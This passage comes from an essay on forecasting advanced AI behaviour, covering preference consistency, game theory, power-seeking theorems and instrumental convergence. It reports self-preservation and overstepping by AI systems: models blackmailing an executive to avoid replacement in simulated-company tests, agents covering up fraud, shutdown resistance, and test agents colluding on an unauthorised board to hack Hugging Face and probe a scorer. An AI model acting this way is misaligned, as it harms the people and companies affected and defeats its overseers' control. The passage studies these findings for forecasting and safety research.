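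Finding and removing contradictions also takes computing power, so we should expect agents to become more consistent mainly in situations they meet often and in which somebody gains from their mistakes. A trading program that faces thousands of skilled opponents a day will probably lose its circular preferences quickly, while a program that writes birthday poems may keep them indefinitely.

A separate objection is that almost any behaviour fits some utility function. The hotel agent might value variety and think three swaps are worth £3. The theory therefore predicts behaviour only if we already know something about the agent, for example that it cares only about its final room and the price.

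### Whether language models have consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers.

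Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

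Larger models were more consistent in several ways:

- They had fewer cycles. A model that answered at random would have a cycle in 25% of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had one in fewer than 1%.
- They treated gambles more like expected-utility maximisers. The utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of its possible results.
- They more often chose what their utilities implied when they could answer freely. One question asked which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models picked the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

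Larger models' preferences also resembled each other more closely, probably because developers train them on much the same text. A forecaster might therefore be able to guess a new model's preferences from those of existing models. But consistent preferences can still be objectionable. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

One result fits the theory less well. Mazeika and colleagues offered the models $1,000 now or a different sum later, and found that larger models' choices were closer to a hyperbolic curve, on which a payment after *n* months is worth

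payment / (1 + *kn*)

Suppose *k* is 0.1. Then $1,150 in two months is worth $958, so the agent takes $1,000 today. If we delay both payments by a year, the $1,000 is worth $455 and the $1,150 is worth $479, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. A year later it will prefer the $1,000 again, and somebody could charge it for switching. People often discount the future this way too. The researchers always offered the $1,000 immediately, so they did not test whether models reverse their choices.

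The method also has weaknesses. A model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between all outcomes, because averaging over both orders of the options hides the bias. Consistency may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines systems in which a language model reads a description of what somebody wants and estimates values in dollars. It finds that no single stable set of values could explain the estimates.

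### Whether preferences affect behaviour

A model may rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring about those it ranks highest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the ranking test on seven models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, so the models were again very consistent.

They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without being told which outcome was at stake. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that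 the judges could detect the difference.

| Prompts compared | How often the first produced better work |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort, no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator, "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% in the first comparison, which covered 8,400 pairs, is not statistically different from chance. The preferred outcomes had no detectable effect on the work, even though the models could improve it when told to.

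This is strong evidence against using the rankings to predict how hard a model will work, but it does not show that they never affect behaviour. A surgeon may have a favourite charity and still operate no better when a sponsor promises to donate to it. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Rankings may therefore predict what a model will choose or recommend better than they predict how well it will perform.

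### Whether mistakes are consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at consistency in a different way. They asked whether a model that makes mistakes repeats the same one or makes a different one each time. Their method splits the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9, but only the first model's mistakes are predictable. The researchers call variance divided by this error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

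Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family programming tasks and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was random. Hard questions could cause both long reasoning and random errors, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were more random.

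The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias (systematic error) fell much faster than their variance (random error).

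Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers specify badly, because training then makes the system better at pursuing the wrong thing, and bias could come to account for most of its errors.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is very different from the ordinary one. Suppose a weak model has an error of 100, of which 40 is variance, and a stronger model has an error of 10, of which 8 is variance. Error-incoherence, the share of error that is variance, doubles from 40% to 80%, even though the variance itself falls to a fifth of what it was. The researchers agreed in the comments that the word had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated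 what the results meant for superintelligence. They still expect trends of this kind to predict the failures of advanced systems better than thought experiments do.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of long reasoning. Longer arguments may make several answers to a question look plausible when a short argument would support only one. The effect would then come from the questions and be little evidence about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

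Users can reduce random errors by combining answers. The average of ten independent answers has a tenth of the variance of a single answer. But an agent that acts in the world often has only one attempt, because it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

### Why the two findings can both be true

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues) finds that larger models have more consistent preferences, while *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues) finds that scale does not reliably make models' errors less random. Both can be true, because the first paper studies preferences, which have no right answer, and the second studies mistakes on tasks that do. Similarly, a diner may always prefer fish to steak and still make a different mistake each time she adds up the bill.

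The tasks also differed in length. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models for single-letter answers, and Hägele and colleagues found that errors were least random when models reasoned briefly. Neither group tested whether a model would still act on its preference for one outcome over another after a week of work.

There are some signs that AI systems might not behave consistently. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites research showing that models drift from their usual persona, the character they normally present, during long conversations and tasks. The further a model drifts, the more readily it complies with harmful requests. The paper nevertheless predicts that models will become more consistent, partly because developers now train them to behave the same way when only irrelevant details of a request change.

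### Why repeated games have many equilibria

When several agents interact, a forecaster needs to know how each will respond to the others. This can make even perfectly consistent agents hard to predict, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, as with the two rival shops that competed on price only once.

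Now suppose that they play repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. Each player gives a point in the next round a weight of δ (delta) compared with a point now. A δ of 0.5 could mean that after every round there is a 50% chance that the game will end. Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

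A player who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which holds when δ is at least 0.5. When δ is 0.4, defecting is worth about 5.7 points and cooperating 5, so cooperation breaks down. When δ is 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 points and defecting 6.5, so neither player gains by defecting.

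But cooperation is only one of many equilibria. The table shows four patterns that two players, Ann and Bob, could sustain by threatening to defect forever if either deviates.

| Pattern | Average points per round (Ann, Bob) | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1, 1 | Any |
| They take turns to defect while the other cooperates | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Both always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0.5 |
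| Both cooperate in odd rounds, and only Ann defects in even rounds | 4, 1.5 | About 0.84 |

If δ is 0.9, all four are equilibria. Bob accepts the last one because 1.5 points a round is better than the 1 he would get if cooperation broke down. More generally, the folk theorem shows that players who are patient enough can sustain almost any division of points that gives each of them more than the punishment would. So even if we know two superintelligences are rational, patient and selfish, we often can't tell from the theory whether they will cooperate, fight or settle on a lopsided deal.

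Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced AI might also change its utility function to make its promises or threats more believable. Suppose that, in a single round of the game above, both players visibly change their goals so that each loses 3 points for betraying a cooperator. Betraying a cooperator is then worth 2 points instead of 5, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one too, because a player who cooperates against a defector still gets nothing.

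### How language models play games

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports how GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played against each other and against simple human-like strategies. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After another player defected once, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round. This is the punishment that sustains cooperation in the table, but if the other player defected by mistake, both players lose the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the game.

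GPT-4 did worse at a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. A fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 failed to match a partner who alternated, even though people recognise this pattern easily.

How a language model plays a game depends on which model it is and how the prompt is worded. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested three models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found them generally more cooperative than people, though their strategies differed under identical conditions. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which describes a tournament between language models and classic strategies, warns that a prompt calling defection a great strategy would heavily bias the results. In a game with many equilibria, a forecaster may therefore learn more from a model's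 training and instructions than from the payoffs.

These models are all old now, and they played for imaginary points. The experiments show that language models did not automatically play as game theory recommends, but the experiments are weak evidence about systems that handle real money or have been trained extensively in negotiation.

### Pricing programs that keep prices high

In a test closer to ordinary business, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues in 2020 simulated two firms whose prices were set by simple learning programs. Each program received only the recent prices and its own profits, and nobody instructed it to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically charged well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.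 The programs had learned a milder form of the punishment that sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The simulated market was much more stable than a real one, and few firms could give their software so many rounds of practice. But Stephanie Assad and colleagues found a similar pattern among German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose by more than a quarter if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. The researchers inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in how the stations set prices, so the evidence is indirect.

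Language models may need far less practice to arrive at high prices. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices without being told to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

These results fit game theory, which allows high prices when firms compete repeatedly, but predicting from theory which price the programs would settle on would have been much harder. The results also weaken the case for one assumption behind Hanson's economy of copied minds, that sellers will keep undercutting each other until the price is close to the cost.

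### What would settle the matter

Researchers would need to test, on long tasks with real consequences, whether systems become more consistent and play equilibrium strategies more often as they become more capable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) usefully defines an agent as consistent over time if its actions continue to fit one developing picture of its goal and plan, without drifting, forgetting commitments or contradicting earlier steps.

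The length of task that a system can complete is not a good substitute for this. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), GPT-5 variants completed 93% of the shortest tasks in which a model controls a physical body but only 7% of the longest, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96% to 4%. These figures do not show that the models lost sight of their goals. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete 82% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of hundred-step tasks, even if its goal never changes. Newer models may also do much better. *The Horizon Gap* points out that the same model can complete longer tasks with better supporting software, so researchers would have to use the same software when comparing models.

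A better test would put an agent in charge of a small business for several weeks. Researchers would offer it the same trade-off, such as paying more for faster delivery, at different times and in different forms, and check whether it chose consistently. They could also offer it a real money pump and see how much it lost. If more capable agents lost less and chose consistently for longer, economic models would become a better guide to their behaviour.

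To study how several agents interact, researchers could compare a model's preferences measured in separate settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that uses fifteen sets of choices to measure a model's preferences, including how it values other people's gains and the environment. It then checks whether these preferences match those inferred from the model's play in strategic games. If they match, a forecaster could use the choices an agent makes alone to predict how it will treat others.

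Researchers should also test games with one equilibrium separately from games with several. In games with one, they can measure how often more capable agents reach it. In games with several, an agent can play optimally and still not do what forecasters expected, so forecasters should have to name the equilibrium before play begins. If they can do this only after watching the same agents play earlier games, game theory has only narrowed the possibilities, and their predictions depend on the agents' history.

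## Whether different goals lead to the same means

If instrumental convergence holds, a forecaster can predict some of what an agent will pursue without knowing its history or its final goals. It is the basis for the most specific forecast anyone has made about superintelligence from general principles alone.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that different goals lead to the same means, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If somebody unplugs it, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them. More computing power would help it play better, so it has a reason to get more, perhaps by breaking into other people's machines. Nobody needs to program either aim, because both follow from the robot's goal.

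Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Bostrom). So the forecast describes what happens if designers do nothing to prevent them.

Real chess programs have never behaved like this. Stockfish chooses only among legal moves and has no information about its power supply. The argument therefore applies only to agents that can reason about themselves and their surroundings, not to every program that is good at a particular task.

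### Bostrom's list and its exceptions

Bostrom named five instrumental goals that he expected a very wide range of agents to share, and gave exceptions to each:

- Survival. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. But a program that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy.
- Keeping its final goals. An agent that wants paperclips should expect fewer of them if somebody makes it want staples instead. It might still change its own goals to make its promises believable.
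- Better cognition. An agent that reasons better makes better decisions. But learning takes time, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need to know much itself. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, which swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its brain.
- Better technology. An agent with better tools gets more from the same materials. It might hold back if a tool would cost more than it was worth, if it had promised not to build it, or if the tool could threaten its own stability.
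- Resources. Matter and energy are useful for almost any project. But an agent without cheap ways to collect them may not find it worthwhile, and competitors may already own them.

Bostrom thought that even a modest goal could lead to unlimited acquisition. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to keep checking the count. If its doubt starts at 1% and halves with each check, the tenth check raises the probability of success by only about 0.001 percentage points. An agent with nothing else to gain would still do that check, but one that cared even slightly about saving electricity would soon stop.

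He also warned that convergence, like other grounds for predicting outcomes, does not make an agent's particular moves easy to predict.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. As a small example, a robot stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to being switched off forever. The right door leads to three rooms, and the robot can settle in any one of them. Its reward depends only on where it ends up.

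Suppose we know nothing about the robot's goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best policy takes the right-hand door three times in four. With 99 rooms behind the right-hand door and one behind the left, it would do so 99 times in 100.

The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The switched-off state gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the robot should go right. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of end states contains a copy of another set, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

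"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power as how well it could do on average across many possible goals. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose the best of two states can expect 2/3, and one that can choose among three can expect 3/4.

The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most have nothing to do with Pac-Man's usual score.

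The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent follows the best possible policy.
- In the result about shutdown, the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so nothing that happens on the way to the end state matters.
- "Most" goals means most arrangements of the rewards, with each arrangement counted equally.

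Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the requirement for a perfect policy in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any procedure whose choices somebody can redirect by changing a setting. One of their examples takes a setting from 1 to 6 and chooses A if it is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that always chooses A. The tendency therefore comes from how many settings lead to each choice, and it doesn't require intelligence.

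More power is not always worth seeking, even within this theory. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case in which gaining power is a detour. Suppose a traveller can take a road to a junction with routes to three towns, or a direct road that serves only two of them. The junction gives her more options, but she will go there only if she wants to visit the third town. If her destination is picked at random from the three, she will take the direct road two times out of three.

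### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. To predict what an agent will pursue, a forecaster therefore also has to consider how much effort the pursuit would take, how likely it is to succeed, and what else the agent could do.

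Gallow then tests Bostrom's list by assuming that an agent's desires are random. He draws a random number for how much the agent would like each way the world might go. He proves that in a one-off decision, for any two actions, the agent is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. He finds no general tendency towards survival, better cognition, better technology or more resources.

He does find that random desires favour three kinds of choice, including actions whose results are more certain and keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will soon choose between prizes A and B, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose A. If it keeps its present desires, it will get whichever prize it now prefers. It therefore compares changing its desires and getting A with the better of two other outcomes, keeping its desires and getting A or keeping them and getting B. If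 we draw the values of these three outcomes independently from the same distribution, the agent will keep its desires two times in three.

The remaining tendency is towards actions that allow more choices later, which is close to what Turner and colleagues found. But Gallow denies that this amounts to a tendency to survive. For example, an agent might be able to either stop playing and live or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Many possible plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with stopping, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

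Critics of Gallow answer that his examples contain no action that works like building a tool. Suppose an agent has ten days to rearrange 100 boxes and can move one box a day. It could instead spend the first day building a trolley, then move ten boxes a day for nine days. Random desires are equally likely to favour a particular plan that uses the trolley or a particular plan that doesn't. But the agent can move 90 boxes with the trolley and only ten without it, so the trolley lets it reach many more arrangements. For most random goals about where the boxes should go, the best plan therefore begins with building the trolley.

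This is a good reply, because a forecaster wants to know how most of the best plans begin rather than which of two complete plans an agent would prefer. The tendency towards certainty that Gallow describes could have the opposite effect if nobody knew whether the trolley would work. He also assumes that we can't infer how much an agent likes one world from how much it likes another. That assumption is false for most goals we can describe. For example, somebody who wants a large garden will probably be nearly as happy with one a metre shorter.

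### How much power an agent would want

Even if most agents want more resources, they may not want enough to endanger anybody. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that whether an action helps an agent depends on what we compare it with. Extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal. But if you want to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop, a million dollars is no better than one dollar. Sharadin concludes that an agent would have a dangerous reason to acquire extreme resources only if its goal required them, or if it had no moderate option. He suggests that a basic income for every agent could remove the danger that comes from having no moderate option.

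Bostrom's paperclip checker is a counterexample, because it could always use more resources to make success slightly more certain. Sharadin accepts that an agent might have this reason to get more resources but thinks it would probably be very weak. Whether the agent would act on it therefore depends on what else the agent cares about and what it would have to give up to get them. An agent with no other goals and no respect for anyone's property might act on a very weak reason if it didn't have to give anything up.

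In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not establish that AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity. In the example with two doors, the robot keeps three rooms available to itself but doesn't lock anyone else out of them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which value the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say nobody has yet formally worked out when seeking power disempowers others. To predict a catastrophe from their theorem, we would also need to know that the agent's options conflict with ours and that it could win.

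### Goals that come from training

Developers do not choose goals at random. If the robot's maker gives the highest reward to switching off at closing time, the best policy takes the left door then, however many rooms are behind the right one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify good rewards, and that some arrangements are more likely than others.

The most serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast is that a system's likelihood of seeking power depends on which goals training actually produces, and we can't learn that by counting all possible goals. Dangerous goals may be rare in practice, even though many are possible, if developers mostly train systems to finish small jobs and then stop, but they may be common if developers mostly train systems to keep working on long projects despite obstacles. The theorem is still a good reason not to assume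 that an unintended goal will be harmless.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested how language models behave when somebody threatens their goals. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the experiments as stress tests in simulated companies. In the best-known experiment, from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a model managed a fictional company's email and was instructed to pursue a goal such as making American industry more competitive. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had a different goal.

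The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In their written reasoning, models often described blackmail as wrong but necessary. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between goals, the models almost never misbehaved.

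In another version, the models learned that their replacement would share their goal. An agent that cares only about its goal has no reason to resist such a replacement, but many models still resorted to blackmail. Either they valued their survival for some other reason, or they were not reasoning from the goal.

These rates do not measure how often a model would blackmail someone in real use. The researchers designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to protect its goal, and they put the affair and the replacement in the same small collection of emails, which may have suggested blackmail. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such case outside the laboratory. The models may also have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said it thought the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

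Later results have been mixed. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never behaved this way in the same scenarios. But it also recognised tests more often than earlier models did, so its behaviour in real use may have improved less. Researchers have also reported that models resisted shutdown in some tests.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments test whether an AI will harm a company with legitimate interests. It instead gives AI agents company goals that conflict with ethical norms, and describes agents that cover up fraud and violent crime. This is a related test, not a replication, but it is useful here because the agents harm people by serving the company, which a forecaster would miss by watching only for agents that rebel against their employers.

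### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

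According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying to understand the test's scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has succeeded, more than to steal the answers. Understanding the scorer is a typical instrumental goal, because it can help an agent get a higher score on many different tasks. In one respect, the attack is better evidence for instrumental convergence than the blackmail experiments, because the test's designers had not arranged for the agents to attack a real company.

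The incident is also weaker evidence because the agents were already doing hacking exercises, so we cannot tell whether agents doing office work would go to similar lengths. In addition, about 500 agents did not join the attack. They may have found it unnecessary once others were doing the work, or they may have objected to it.

### Three explanations

People who predicted this kind of behaviour from instrumental convergence assumed that an agent would work out which means would help it reach its goal. The models' behaviour has at least two other possible explanations.

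Training may have given models a habit of completing tasks whatever the consequences. A model that developers have rewarded for high scores on millions of tasks may look for ways around every obstacle, even when this serves no further goal. Models may also imitate fiction. Their training text includes many stories in which a computer turns on the people who want to replace it, and a model placed in a similar scene may simply continue the story.

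Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of a test at a time.

| Change to the test | If the model reasons about means | If it has a habit of completing tasks | If it imitates stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful act can no longer help | It stops | It may continue | It continues if the scene still fits the story |
| The task is unlike anything that developers score in training | No change if the goal is the same | The behaviour becomes rarer | No change |
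| The same choice appears in a dull setting that resembles no story about AI | No change | No change | The behaviour becomes rarer |
| Developers remove stories about rebellious AI from the training text | No change | No change | The behaviour becomes rarer |

The existing experiments do not settle the question. Models behaved well when nobody threatened them or their goals, as we would expect if they reason about means. But removing the threat also removes the story they might be imitating, so imitation would explain the result equally well. The use of blackmail to prevent replacement by a system with the same goal fits imitation better, unless the models doubted that the replacement would do the job properly. The attack on Hugging Face best fits a habit learned in training, because scorers decide what training reinforces. Several of these causes could also act together in the same model.

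The answer matters most for predicting future systems. If models reason about means, more capable ones will find harmful means in situations nobody has tested. If they imitate stories, changing the training text may be enough to stop them. If the behaviour is a habit from training, it should be strongest in tasks like those developers score, so developers would know where to look for it.

### What theory did not foresee

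Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that AI systems would have reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. Models have since done both in tests. But neither writer's argument implied that a model would defend itself against a replacement with the same goal. Their arguments also gave no way to calculate that one model would choose blackmail in 79% of runs and another in 96%, or that a model released a few months later would almost never do so.

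They also reasoned mainly about a single agent. Bostrom admitted that other powerful agents complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands, but he was thinking of agents that compete for resources. The July agents instead shared what they found with hundreds of others.

Bostrom expected agents to value many kinds of information, which would include knowing how a scorer works. But a test designer relying only on his list might have guarded the computers, the money and the off switch, and had no particular reason to guard the scorer.

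## What follows from unknown unknowns

A test designer who guards the money and the off switch, but never thinks of the scorer, has missed an unknown unknown, a possibility that nobody has thought of. People who doubt that anyone can foresee a superintelligence's behaviour often appeal to unknown unknowns, but they use the phrase for three different arguments:

- Incomplete physics. Our physical laws may be wrong or incomplete, so a superintelligence might do things that we think impossible.
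- Unforeseen options. Even if our physics is right, a superintelligence might find a way to do something that no person has thought of.
- Missed considerations. Our reasoning about AI may leave out a fact that would reverse the conclusion.

They also draw three conclusions: that anything may happen, that forecasters should be less confident, and that developers should be more cautious. An argument for one of these may not support the others. A driver in thick fog should be less sure of what is ahead and should slow down, but the fog gives her no reason to think that anything at all could be on the road.

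### Theories that nobody had thought of

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford summarises his historical evidence that people miss important possibilities. Scientists often choose a theory by comparing the candidates they know and keeping the one that best explains the evidence. This works only if the right theory is among the candidates, and Stanford argues that it often was not. Mechanics moved from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to modern physics. Each time, the evidence people already had also supported the later theory, but nobody had thought of it yet. Stanford infers that our best theories probably also have equally well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of.

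*Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* uses Charles Darwin's theory of heredity as its example. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive cells and pass to the offspring. Gemmules could lie dormant for several generations, which would explain why a child sometimes resembles a distant ancestor. On this theory, a father's nose helps to cause his daughter's nose, whereas in modern genetics both noses have a common cause in the genes that father and daughter share. Darwin did not see that a common-cause theory could explain the facts equally well, even when his cousin Francis Galton presented one.

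Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, accept that Darwin made this mistake but deny that biologists in general did. Critics such as George Henry Lewes and Federico Delpino objected that the only evidence for gemmules came from the facts they were supposed to explain. They wanted independent evidence that gemmules existed and could do what Darwin claimed. Later biologists met this standard by tracing inherited differences to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids.

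This reply helps identify the safest claims, which are about causes that somebody has isolated and tested, but it does not show that today's scientists have thought of everything. Explanations of AI behaviour rarely meet that standard yet. Researchers can compare three explanations for why models blackmailed an executive, but the right one may be one they have not thought of.

### What new physics would change

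Even if physicists have missed a better fundamental theory, its predictions would probably match the present theory's wherever physicists have tested them. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel explained light as waves in an elastic solid that filled all of space. James Clerk Maxwell later explained it with electric and magnetic fields, and physicists eventually abandoned the idea of the solid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes the philosopher John Worrall, who argues that Maxwell's theory kept Fresnel's equations as well as his successful predictions.

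Physicists can calculate how little some predictions changed. Einstein's formula for the energy of a moving object is approximately

energy = ½*mv*² × (1 + ¾ *v*²/*c*²)

where *m* is the object's mass, *v* its speed and *c* the speed of light. Newton's formula leaves out the part in brackets. For an airliner flying at 250 metres a second, this makes a difference of about one part in two trillion.

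A well-tested law gives reliable predictions under the conditions in which people have tested it, but it may not hold in others. Nineteenth-century chemists weighed substances before and after reactions and concluded that mass never changes. In fact, when a kilogram of coal burns, the products are about a third of a millionth of a gram lighter than the coal and oxygen, a difference no balance of the time could have detected. Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 reduces the mass by nearly a gram. The old law was almost exactly right for chemistry, but people who applied it to uranium would have missed the possibility of nuclear weapons.

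Experts also ruled out nuclear power. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". In the experiments he knew about, bombarding atoms used far more energy than it released. Soon afterwards, Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up releases particles that break up others. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in 1942. Rutherford was right that his own method could not produce useful power, but he had not thought of a chain reaction.

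Conservation of energy survived all of this, and physicists have since tested it in nuclear reactions as well as chemical ones. New physics is therefore more likely to give a superintelligence another source of energy than to let it make energy from nothing. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) adds that new laws can also rule out options. For example, the light-speed limit on travel was unknown in 1850.

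He also describes a way to find evidence against some loopholes. If anyone could travel back to our time, we might expect to have met visitors from the future. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why no aliens have reached us. This evidence is weak, because there may be no aliens and time travellers may hide, but it counts against any loophole that many civilisations could discover and whose use we would notice.

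Gaps in known physics are therefore a reason to be less confident about limits in conditions that nobody has tested. They do not imply that anything may happen, and they hardly affect forecasts about the next few decades.

### How far the reply protects economics and psychology

In *After the Singularity*, Porter (1997) asked the Extropians list what would stay the same after a singularity. He suggested the laws of physics and, less confidently, some laws of economics.

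He was right to be less confident about economics, because economists have fewer well-tested predictions for a new theory to preserve. Yudkowsky notes that macroeconomic models are linked so loosely to the data that it is hard to tell which, if any, are approximately true. Psychology has a similar problem. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published experiments in 2015, only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

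Even a well-tested economic prediction may apply only to people. When surgeons' pay rises, the number of surgeons grows slowly, because training them takes about a decade. Economists could confirm this in every country and still be wrong about AI systems that do similar work, because their owners could copy them in minutes. A new theory could therefore agree with everything economists have learned about human labour markets but make very different predictions about AI.

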